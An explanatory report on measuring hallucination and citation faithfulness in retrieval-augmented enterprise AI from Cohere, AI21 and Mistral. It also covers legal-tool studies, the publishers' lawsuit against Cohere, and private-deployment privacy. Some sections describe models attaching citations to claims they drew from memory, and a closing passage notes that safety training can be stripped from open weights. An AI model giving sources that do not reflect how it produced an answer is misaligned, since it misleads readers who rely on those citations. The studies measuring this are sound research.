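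A separate experiment tested Mistral's 7B model on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. The model answered 6.6 per cent correctly without documents and 28.8 per cent with them. Most of the gain came from fewer abstentions, which fell from 29.8 to 11.8 per cent, while wrong answers fell only from 63.6 to 59.4 per cent. The researchers then trained the model on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 where the text was insufficient. The trained model declined only 2.2 per cent of questions and got 74.8 per cent wrong. The researchers got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged and adding a small statistical filter, which uses the model's stated confidence and a judgement of whether the text is sufficient to withhold doubtful answers. Among the answers given, the share that were correct rose by 2 to 10 per cent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma.

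All these models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them, so the percentages are no guide to a current product.

### How testers check an answer against its document

People can read each answer beside its source and mark what the source does not support. Their judgement is usually the standard for the other methods, but it is slow and expensive, and they disagree about whether inferences count as supported. Suppose the bank's assistant writes that the 2026 cap is €30 higher than the 2024 one. Neither policy says this, but it follows from the two together. One reader will accept it and another will mark it as unsupported. Tired readers also miss errors in long documents, and a reader without legal training may not notice that a court case does not establish what the answer claims.

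A trained detector is a smaller model that scores how well a document supports an answer. Vectara, an American company that sells search and answering software, uses its own detector, HHEM, to run a public hallucination leaderboard. The score runs from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. A detector costs little to run and applies the same standard every time, but when hallucinations are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real ones.

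Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of unsupported summaries and wrongly flags 3 per cent of good ones. If 2 per cent of a model's summaries are really unsupported, the measured rate will be

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.5 per cent,

and about two-thirds of the flagged summaries will be fine. A model with twice as many real errors would score 6.1 per cent, which looks only a third worse. These figures are invented, but Vectara's researchers accept that the problem is real. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, cite the limitations of current detection methods as their reason for developing FaithJudge, in which a large language model judges answers with the help of examples that people have labelled.

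General-purpose models now do much of this judging. In the FACTS Grounding test, Google DeepMind (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o assess answers to 1,719 examples. The judges first decided whether an answer addressed the request and then whether the document supported it, so an accurate answer that didn't address the request could not score well. Google used judges from three companies partly because a judge may give higher marks to its own model family, as the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes.

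How well judges work depends on the task. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on facts from his own life in *MonperrusBench* and found that the best judges identified known errors with an F1 of 0.93. F1 combines the share of real errors a judge catches with the share of the errors it flags that are real, and a perfect score is 1. But checking a date of birth against a known answer is easier than deciding whether a forty-page contract supports a sentence.

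Searching for the exact expected words is not a safe alternative to using a model as judge. Joren and colleagues graded the same answers both ways. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on MuSiQue questions with sufficient text, the word search marked 60.1 per cent of answers correct and the model judge marked 83.4 per cent. The word search had rejected answers such as "August 13, 1896" because the answer key had "13 August 1896". Model judges introduce other errors, including mistakes in the instructions people give them. In the printed instructions for one of the team's judges, the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient" are swapped. This may be only a misprint, since the judge still agreed with the human labels 88 per cent of the time.

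### The three vendors beside the larger laboratories

Vectara's leaderboard is the one public test with results for all three companies. Each model summarises a set of articles using only what they contain. A copy from 12 August 2025, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has these results:

| Model | Developer | Share of summaries with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 4.1% |
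| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Alibaba | 4.4% |
| Command A | Cohere | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 4.5% |
| Jamba 1.6 Mini | AI21 | 4.6% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 4.6% |

In this table, Cohere, AI21 Labs and Mistral AI match Anthropic and OpenAI, but a Chinese model with only 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, also matches Claude Sonnet 4. The test used 1,000 articles, so the gap between the top and bottom rows is five summaries. The 95 per cent interval around Command A's 4.5 per cent runs from about 3.2 to 5.8, which covers every model in the table. The results suggest that these models were about equally good at summarising Vectara's old articles, a task that had become too easy to separate them.

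Vectara reached much the same view and replaced the test in late 2025. The new set has over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are difficult, such as a manual on how an electronic chip starts up. Hallucination rates rose sharply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had 13.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3 per cent. In its commentary on the results, Vectara named a Mistral Large model among those close behind but did not mention any model from Cohere or AI21.

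Error rates rose on the new leaderboard because the test became harder, not because the models became worse. Longer articles with harder content give more opportunities for error, and the new instructions let a summary run to 20 per cent of the length of the original. If each sentence of a summary has a 1 per cent chance of being unsupported, a summary of five sentences has a 4.9 per cent chance of containing an error, and one of twelve sentences has an 11.4 per cent chance. Rates from the old and new leaderboards therefore cannot be compared, and a vendor that still quotes 4 per cent from the summer of 2025 is quoting a result from the easier test.

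Larger laboratories' models still had high rates in May 2026. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a blog's digest of Vectara's table, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 10.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0. Capable models may do badly here because they draw conclusions and add background, which Vectara's instructions forbid. This is a problem for a lawyer who wants a strict summary, but may not be for an analyst who wants the conclusions. Vectara also sells its detector and a product that corrects hallucinations, so it gains when buyers think the problem is serious. To its credit, it keeps the articles private so that developers cannot train on them.

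Gemini 3 Pro failed more often on Google's own test than on Vectara's. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which includes an updated version of FACTS Grounding, ranks the model first overall, with a grounding score of 69.0 per cent, plus or minus 2.1 points. Its answers therefore failed about 31 per cent of the time, against 13.6 per cent on Vectara's test. Both tests measure faithfulness to a supplied document, but they use different tasks and judges, and FACTS also fails a response that does not address the request. Google compiled the ranking that its own model leads, though other companies' models have served among the judges. Google DeepMind (2025) published results for 15 leading models. Google keeps part of the test private and publishes the rest, so a buyer considering a smaller vendor can run the public examples on that vendor's model.

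*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures what models remember and whether they decline when they do not know. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and does not involve documents. The main score runs from −100 to 100. It adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives zero for abstentions, which is close to the grading Kalai and colleagues recommend with a penalty of 1.

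In a copy from 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives Cohere's Command A+ the third-lowest hallucination rate, 14 per cent, after two versions of Google's Gemini 4 with 4 and 11 per cent. Command A+ is not in the top three for the main score or for accuracy, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 68 per cent.

The definition of this rate is unusual. Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not get right, including those it declined. So the rate measures what a model does when it fails, which is a different thing from how often its answers are wrong. Suppose two models face 1,000 questions and give no partly correct answers:

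| | Cautious model | Knowledgeable model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 600 |
| Wrong | 112 | 160 |
| Declined | 688 | 240 |
| Hallucination rate as defined here | 14% | 40% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 36% | 21% |

The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate, but a user who receives an answer from it is more likely to be misled. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' table, at 1 per cent, presumably because it declined to answer nearly everything. Command A+ may know far more than the cautious model in the example, but its 14 per cent rate alone is not enough to establish that.

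The rate is still useful to Cohere's customers, because a model that declines to answer when it can't recall a fact is a good starting point for a system that should rely on documents. But the rate does not predict how the model behaves when given a related but insufficient passage, which is where Joren and colleagues found most of the trouble. In version 1.1, from October 2026, Artificial Analysis also dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models now have lower main scores even though the models have not changed.

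Reported hallucination rates thus vary widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites rates between 22 and 94 per cent for 26 top models on a new accuracy benchmark. These figures don't contradict Vectara's 4 per cent, because the two benchmarks measure different things.

### The vendors' claims and the legal research test

The vendors' own claims are hard to compare with these results. Cohere measured a 20 per cent improvement internally for Command A+, but if that is a relative gain, the success rate could have risen from 50 to 60 per cent or from 80 to 96. Mistral describes its models as "deeply trained" to ground their answers. Its good rankings on both versions of Vectara's leaderboard are consistent with this for summaries, but they don't test whether a model finds the right policy among several. AI21's claim that Contextual Answers "prevents" made-up answers is the strongest,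 and it looks implausible because models from much larger companies gave wrong answers to between 3 and 25 per cent of Joren and colleagues' questions even when the text was sufficient.

AI21 researchers published an early benchmark, FACTOR, in 2023. Each test item pairs a true statement from a collection such as Wikipedia with three generated false variants. The model passes if it gives the true version the highest probability, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. FACTOR was easy to build from any collection of text and suited the models of its time, which mostly continued text. It is now outdated because customers receive written answers, and a model can rank the true statement first and still write something false in its own answer.

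The best outside test of a "hallucination-free" claim comes from legal research, where vendors had promised something close to that. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University wrote more than 200 legal queries and registered them in advance, so they could not drop inconvenient ones after seeing the answers. They ran the queries on Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, on Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, and on GPT-4, then reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement, for example by citing a real case for something it did not decide.

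The legal tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of the queries. Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two and was accurate only 42 per cent of the time. All three did better than GPT-4, so retrieval from legal databases helped, but it was far from eliminating hallucinations.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both objected to the study. Its first version covered Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool, because the researchers could not get access to it, and critics complained that they had tested the wrong product. Thomson Reuters then gave the team access to the Westlaw tool, which did worse than Ask Practical Law AI. The company replied that its internal tests showed accuracy of about 90 per cent on the questions its customers actually ask. LexisNexis said its promise covered only the linked citations, which lead to real documents, and not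 every sentence of an answer.

Much of this dispute depends on the choice of questions. The Stanford team included queries designed to cause trouble, such as ones that rest on a false premise. Lawyers probably ask fewer of these in ordinary work, so 17 to 33 per cent may overstate the rate in normal use. But the Stanford queries and the definition of an error are public, whereas outsiders cannot check the 90 per cent figure. Even if that figure is right, one answer in ten contains a problem. LexisNexis's defence is weaker, since few customers who read "hallucination-free" in an advertisement would take it to mean only that the links work. The products have changed since 2024, and none of them was made by Cohere, AI21 or Mistral. But they use the method that Cohere and Mistral sell, and they draw on a better-kept library than most companies have.

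### What a rate means in use

Even a sound figure comes with uncertainty from the size of the test. If a tester finds 30 errors in 1,000 answers, the measured rate p is 3 per cent, and the usual 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97/1000),

or about 1.9 to 4.1 per cent. If the bank's assistant handles 400 questions a day, that means between 8 and 16 wrong answers daily. Another model with 4 per cent on a similar test might be no worse at all. To separate a true 3 per cent from a true 4, a tester needs roughly 2,600 answers from each model, or fewer if both answer the same questions. The interval covers only the luck of the sample. It does not allow for a faulty detector, or for the difference between news articles and the bank's expense policies.

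A low error rate per step can also become a high one per task. Agents like those Cohere and Mistral now promote may search, read, calculate, fill in a form and send it. If a task takes ten steps and each independently succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). For 98 per cent of such tasks to succeed, each step would need to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time. The 82 per cent figure is a rough guide because real steps are not independent. An error in the first search can spoil everything after it, while a later check may catch it.

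A customer's own test avoids some of these problems because it uses the customer's documents and definition of an error, but chance still affects the result. If the bank's staff marked the replies to 300 real questions and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, since a system with that rate would answer 300 questions without a mistake about one time in twenty.

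## Checking whether citations support and explain the answer

An overall error rate does not identify the wrong answers. Vendors offer citations so that the bank's employee can open the cited policy and check the answer. Whether this works depends on whether the claim is true, whether the cited passage supports it, and whether the model took it from that passage.

Whether a claim is true and whether the cited passage supports it are separate questions. If the assistant gives the 2026 cap as €150 and cites a chunk of the old policy that is missing its date, the passage supports a false claim. If it gives €180 and cites the passage about deadlines, the claim is true but the passage doesn't support it. It is harder to tell whether the model took the claim from the cited passage. Suppose the assistant writes "within 30 days" and cites the passage that sets this deadline. Thirty days is a common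 deadline in company policies, so the model might have produced it from its training and then attached a passage that happened to agree. Nobody would notice until the bank shortened the deadline to 14 days and the assistant still answered 30 days with a citation.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and as faithful if the passage also causally influenced the statement. Vectara and Google use "faithfulness" to mean only that the passage supports the statement, so a high faithfulness score on their tests is not evidence about where a claim came from.

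### Citation precision and recall

The usual measures of support come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that their citations fully support. Suppose an answer has five sentences, four of them carry one citation each, and three of those citations hold up:

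precision = 3/4 = 75 per cent

recall = 3/5 = 60 per cent

Deleting the bad citation would raise precision to 100 per cent but leave recall at 60 per cent, so a vendor that reports only precision may be selling a system that cites very little.

Sentences with several citations need an extra rule. For example, the claim that the 2026 cap is €30 higher than the 2024 one needs both travel policies, but the assistant might also cite the passage on deadlines. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) counts a citation as irrelevant only if it cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining citations together still can. Both policies are therefore relevant and the deadline passage is irrelevant, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 1.

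Liu and colleagues had 34 people judge the cited answers that four search engines gave to 1,450 queries in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported their sentence. The engines varied widely around these averages. For Bing Chat, 89.5 per cent of citations supported their sentence, while for YouChat, citations fully supported only 11.1 per cent of sentences.

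Gao and colleagues automated the measurement in a benchmark called ALCE, which replaces the human judges with a trained detector. The detector agreed with people on 85.1 per cent of recall judgements and 77.6 per cent of precision judgements. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, counted nine later studies that reused the benchmark. ChatGPT's recall was 73.6 per cent on ambiguous factual questions but 51.1 per cent on open-ended questions from Reddit. When the researchers had it answer the factual questions from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, its answers were nearly as correct, but recall fell to 26.7 per cent.

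Gao and colleagues also found that a system can get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top search result word for word and citing it. Evaluations should therefore measure usefulness as well as citation precision and recall.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer testing covers deep research agents, which run many web searches and write a long cited report. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models at the accounting firm PwC. Among the leading models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim only between 39 per cent of the time (GPT-5 Mini) and 77 per cent (Claude Opus 4.5). More searching made this worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the support rate fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for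 Claude Opus 4.6.

The scoring was strict. A language model judged whether each claim was supported and marked uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, which may be more than the citation was meant to cover. Mistral's only entry was Pixtral Large, which produced a cited report for 16.7 per cent of queries. Its claims were supported 51.4 per cent of the time, but this figure may rest on five reports, because the published success rates fit 30 queries per model better than the 130 the paper describes. The test included no models from Cohere or AI21.

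Other tests give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. It also reports that commercial systems fabricate 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses they cite. A system limited to a company's own files largely avoids this problem, because simply checking the passage IDs catches invented sources.

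*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces mistakes through three open-source research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. Agents that summarised one document made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final report came from the agent that assembled it. About 31 per cent of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source that an earlier agent had recorded. Buyers of the agent products that Cohere and Mistral now promote should therefore test citations in the finished document as well as in single answers.

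### Post-rationalised citations

A post-rationalised citation can pass all of these tests. Wallat and colleagues looked for such citations in Cohere's Command R+, a 2024 model with 104 billion parameters. They ran a compressed version with Cohere's prompt template, which follows the four stages described earlier, and tested it on 1,444 questions from real users with answers in Wikipedia.

The model answered each question from five passages. The researchers then added a phrase it had cited, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and asked the question again. The altered passage contained the phrase but no facts to support it, so a model that cited by meaning should have ignored that passage.

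| Passage that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The 12 per cent is 116 of the 936 cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, and the other percentages were presumably calculated the same way.

Wallat and colleagues overstate their result when they say that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness. The 57 per cent is the share of planted passages that Command R+ cited under one condition. This is good evidence that the model often chose sources by matching words, but the experiment did not measure how many of its ordinary citations are post-rationalised. It also did not establish that the answers came from memory, since the model may have read the right passage and then cited carelessly.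 The researchers call their evidence limited and the test preliminary.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and added runs without the planted words. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added four words from its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. When they planted words in a relevant but uncited passage, the model switched its citation to that passage in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9 per cent on web text.

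These rates are far below 57 per cent. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, even those where the phrase did not reappear. Counting as Wallat and colleagues did would raise the 14.0 per cent to perhaps 23 at most. The citation format may explain more of the gap. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the real source, whereas Command R+ can attach several sources to one phrase and could add the planted one to the others. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions.

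They then tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was slightly worse. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether answers come from memory. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that repeats the original value must have got it from training. This happened for 1.2 per cent of claims with the smallest Qwen model and 15.7 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory still carried a citation. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the original date for 4.6 per cent of claims when the false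 date was two to five years off and 16.3 per cent when it was more than a century off, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject.

Abbas and colleagues report that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at spotting claims from memory. They explain that the model picks a passage that agrees with its memory. This accounts well for ordinary use but doesn't fit their experiment, where the edit had removed the original date from every passage. There, the checker had missed a wrong date. With Qwen2.5-7B, plain code that searched the cited passage for the claimed date would have flagged all 35 claims from memory and only about 3.5 per cent of the other cited claims. In ordinary use, when memory and passage agree, comparing the claim with the passage can't reveal whether the model used its memory or the passage.

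van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B by copying internal values from one run into another. They found that the decision to cite depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document, and could run in parallel with the process that produced the answer. Heuss also worked on the Command R+ study, so this is not an independent confirmation.

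These findings may apply only partly to a company's files. None of the follow-up studies used a model from Cohere, AI21 or Mistral, and Cohere has since replaced Command R+. Most of the questions could be answered from Wikipedia, so a model could often rely on memory. The bank's hotel caps are private, so answers from memory are a risk mainly for generic rules such as the 30-day deadline. Matching by words is probably the larger danger, because the bank's old and new travel policies use nearly the same words.

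### Trust and checking

Citations protect readers only if readers open them, and these studies offer only indirect evidence on whether they do. Liu and colleagues' judges rated how useful each answer seemed before they examined its sources. The average rating was 4.50 out of 5, although about half the sentences lacked full support. YouChat had the worst citations and the highest rating. The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96, but it was based on only four search engines, with ratings between 4.34 and 4.62. The judges also never saw the same answers without citations, so the study cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of fluent writing.

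Van Dort and Heuss cite research in which explanations raised people's trust in AI output even when the explanations were misleading, and Liu and colleagues suspect that users may not bother to check sources. The time it takes is one reason not to. Liu and colleagues' judges needed about four minutes to rate an answer and check its citations. At that pace, checking the bank's 400 daily answers would take almost 27 hours of staff time, though the bank's answers are shorter. Citations therefore seem likely to increase trust more than they increase checking. The bank could find out by logging how often employees open a cited policy, and by planting a few wrong answers in a trial and counting how many get reported.

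### The publishers' suit against Cohere

False attribution can also harm the source. In February 2025, news and magazine publishers including The Atlantic, The Guardian and Condé Nast sued Cohere in a New York federal court (*Advance Local Media v. Cohere*). According to Engadget's *Major publishers sue AI startup Cohere over copyright infringement*, they accused it of training on more than 4,000 copyrighted works without permission and of passing large parts of articles to users. They also claimed that Cohere infringed their trademarks by presenting invented text under their names. In one example, text labelled as a Guardian article about Hamas's attack on the Nova music festival confused the attack with a 2020 shooting in Nova Scotia.

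The publishers want the maximum damages of $150,000 per work, or $600 million for 4,000 works. Cohere called the suit "misguided and frivolous" and said it had long prioritised controls that reduce the risk of infringement.

Cohere asked the court to dismiss much of the case. It argued that many summaries copy nothing protected because Command "incorporates the abstracted facts into new and original sentences" (quoted in *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss*, a 2025 post on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World). This is a serious argument, since copyright covers an article's wording and not its facts. But Judge Colleen McMahon rejected the motion in full on 13 November 2025. She found that the publishers had "adequately alleged" outputs similar to their articles in both quantity and quality (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright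 claim against AI start-up Cohere*).

The surviving claims include one over "substitutive summaries", which could replace the original article, and the trademark claims over invented text, according to a law firm's summary, Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). The ruling means only that the allegations would make a valid case if the publishers proved them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast Copyright Lawsuit Over Cohere’s AI Training Advances* (2025), Cohere had challenged the direct infringement claim only over outputs, so the judge did not rule on whether training on the articles was lawful.

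In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to give Cohere their policies on using AI in newsrooms (Weld, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*, 2026). Motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide claims without a trial, are due on 18 December 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*, 2026).

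Developers face two main complaints, copying and invention, and reducing one can worsen the other. Liu and colleagues found that search engines whose sentences stayed closer to the cited page also had higher citation precision, so training for precision may encourage the copying that publishers object to. Looser wording reduces copying but leaves more room for invention. A bank that searches only its own policies has no copyright problem, but one that adds news or licensed research to its document store should ask who pays if a publisher sues.

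### Auditing a sample of cited answers

A customer such as a bank can check citations itself with a few hundred logged answers. The bank should draw questions at random from real use, plus a separate sample on recently changed policies, where errors are most likely. It should report the two samples separately, since combining them would distort the average. For each answer, it needs the exact passages the model received, because the document store may have changed since.

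The auditors then split each answer into claims. Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences, but the sentence "The cap is €180 a night, and you must claim within 30 days" makes two claims, and a source may support only one of them. For each claim, two people independently record whether it needs a source and whether the cited passage supports it fully, partly or not at all. A third person settles disagreements.

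Someone who knows the current policy should separately judge whether the answer is true, preferably afterwards. Abbas and colleagues found that when an answer followed the altered passage and was plainly false, their annotators tended to wrongly attribute it to the model's memory.

Raw agreement between the two auditors can mislead when most citations are good. If each marks 90 per cent of claims as supported, they will agree 82 per cent of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

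κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 90 per cent can give a kappa of only 0.44. Hirsch and colleagues reached 0.71 with annotators who sorted 50 sentences into six categories. If kappa is much lower than that, the instructions probably need rewriting before anyone relies on the labels.

To test where claims came from, the auditors copy the document store, change a value in every passage and title where it appears, such as 30 days to 25, and ask the question again. They should skip questions that contain the value, and rerun the question before the edit to confirm that the answer is stable. If the assistant still gives 30 days after the edit, the figure came from training.

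The auditors should count these failures separately, because each has a different cause:

| Failure | Example at the bank | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| No supplied passage supports the claim | "A manager must sign every claim" | The model, or a search that found too little |
| Another supplied passage supports it, but the cited one does not | "€180 a night", citing the deadline passage | The citation method |
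| A supported claim has no citation | "Within 30 days", with no source | The instructions to the model |
| The cited passage supports a false claim | "€180 a night", after a memo raised the cap to €190 | The document store |
| The claim survives a change to its source | "Within 30 days", after an edit to 25 | The model's training |
| The system declines although the passages hold the answer | "The documents give no deadline" | The threshold for abstaining |

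Claims from one answer share the same passages and tend to fail together, so 400 claims from 200 answers provide less evidence than 400 independent claims. Khan and Bhuyan accounted for this by resampling whole questions when calculating their margins of error. The edited-value test needs almost no human labelling once the auditors have chosen the questions, so the bank can repeat it whenever its vendor changes the model.

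## Private deployment and the risks that documents bring in

Auditing cited answers requires a log of every question and the passages the model received. The bank's log would contain customer complaints, draft contracts and personnel matters as well as hotel caps, so the bank has to know who else can read it. That depends mostly on where the model runs.

### Where the model runs and who can read the data

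Most developers start with the vendor's own platform, which many customers share and reach over the internet through an API. The vendor receives each question and the passages that the bank's search found for it. Over months, it receives the passages that employees need most, though never the whole document store.

Under Cohere's *Enterprise Data Commitments*, the company logs prompts and answers on its platform and deletes them after 30 days. It keeps them longer if a law or contract requires it, or if its systems flag possible misuse, in which case its safety and security staff may read them. Customers who don't want Cohere to train on their data have to turn this off in the settings. The commitments cover only paying customers, so different terms apply to a team that tests real files with a trial key.

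Mistral's periods depend on the product, according to Mistral's *Privacy Policy* (2025):

| Mistral service | How long Mistral keeps inputs and outputs |
|---|---|
| Most API calls | 30 days, to monitor abuse |
| Agents API | Until the customer closes its account |
| Chat assistant | Until the user deletes the conversation or the account |

The policy does not apply to personal data that Mistral handles on behalf of companies. Mistral's *Data Processing Addendum* still lets it use this data for its own abuse monitoring and train on any exchange that a user rates with a thumbs up or down. An employee who gives a wrong answer about a client a thumbs down may therefore add that exchange to Mistral's training data.

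Both companies also offer zero data retention, which means they do not keep prompts or answers once the answer is complete. Cohere grants it only to enterprise customers that make extra commitments about their use, because it cannot monitor for misuse in the same way without logs. Mistral asks for a legitimate reason and may refuse. Mistral's *Zero data retention* also excludes services that must store data to work, including agents, uploaded files and the document libraries described earlier. To get zero retention, the bank would therefore have to run its own search and put the passages into an ordinary request, instead of having Mistral's platform store and search its policies.

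A dedicated cloud separates the bank from the vendor's other customers, though not necessarily from the vendor. According to Mistral's *AI Studio*, each customer on the dedicated version of Mistral's platform has isolated storage and a private network, but Mistral still owns and manages the machines. Cohere also manages its equivalent, Model Vault, and does not say in its published data commitments which rules apply to it.

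Cohere's *Deployment Options* describes two alternatives. The bank can use the models through a cloud company's service, such as Amazon Bedrock, or install them in its own account with the cloud company. Cohere says it receives no prompts or answers in either case, but the data is still on the cloud company's machines, so the bank needs to read that company's terms too. The bank can't rely on the label "virtual private cloud" to tell who runs an installation, because Cohere uses it for one that the customer controls, while Mistral's *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS* uses it for one that Mistral manages.

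With an on-premises installation, the bank runs the model on its own hardware and only its own administrators can read the logs. It also has to buy the processors and maintain the software, with guidance from Cohere, according to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*. In *Private deployments*, Cohere claims to have "zero access to the data you process". That agrees with its data commitments on prompts and answers, but Cohere may still receive usage data under the contract, such as how often people use the model and which features they open.

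An air-gapped installation has no connection to outside networks. Cohere and Mistral both offer this, and in September 2026 Mistral announced a partnership with the data company Cloudera to run its models in such environments. Nothing leaves unless someone carries it out, and security fixes have to be carried in the same way, so the bank may run software with a known fault for longer than a connected customer would.

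AI21 also promoted its Jamba models for private installation and published their weights. It has since stopped selling them as stand-alone products. Customers that installed a copy can presumably keep running it, but they should ask who will fix it if something goes wrong.

### What privacy protects and what it costs

Private deployment protects trade secrets such as a manufacturer's designs, and it reduces the number of companies that hold personal data. Cohere says a customer with a private installation does not need a data processing agreement with Cohere, because the company receives no prompts or answers.

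Private deployment also gives the customer more control over which country's law applies. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, an entry in a public archive of companies' terms, reported that Mistral had added the United States to the places where it handled personal data on Google's cloud, previously only Ireland. In the same revision, Mistral narrowed its promise to notify customers from any change in its list of subcontractors to additions and replacements only, so it would not have to announce another change of location like this one. Mistral's *Services* now describes its hosted service as running in the EU. Data on a European server may still be subject to American law, which can oblige an American cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad.

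With private deployment, a vendor cannot see how customers use its model, so it cannot detect misuse. On its own platform, Cohere watches for attempts to obtain harmful output and revokes the access of accounts that abuse the system. It can do neither on a customer's isolated server. In its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, Cohere commits to ensuring that private customers "understand and recognize their responsibility" for monitoring. Cohere makes zero retention on its platform conditional on extra commitments, yet it suggests private deployment, where it sees even less, to customers with sensitive data. This is odd, though its private contracts may contain similar commitments.

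Mistral's contracts give it a limited check on private deployments. In its terms for customers' own infrastructure, Mistral (2026) reserves the right to one audit a year, with ten business days' notice and access to the customer's premises and computers. If it finds unauthorised use, it can charge for it or order the customer to destroy the copies. Customers must also report any leak of the weights immediately. The audit suits a company trying to catch unpaid use, but the notice period would give someone misusing the model two weeks to remove the evidence. The audit may also be a yearly exception to the claim that "your data stays within your walls".

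Mistral and Cohere both publish model weights. They cannot recall downloaded copies, and anyone who has a copy can train away its safety behaviour. Several of Mistral's open models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows use for any purpose. Other developers made one model, Zephyr, from a Mistral model without its safety training. In a Bloomberg study described below, Zephyr gave unsafe answers to 38.5 per cent of harmful questions, compared with 8.7 and 20.5 per cent for Mistral's own two versions.

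The companies have reasons for accepting this. Cohere rates malicious uses such as writing malware as unlikely in companies, which usually control what employees do with their equipment. It also argues that risk depends on who uses a model and which data it can reach, which the customer knows better than Cohere does. Banks and hospitals are often not allowed to let outsiders read their records. The argument for relying on the customer is reasonable for a bank with a security department, but it is weaker for a small firm with nobody to read the logs, and it fails if the customer itself is misusing the model.

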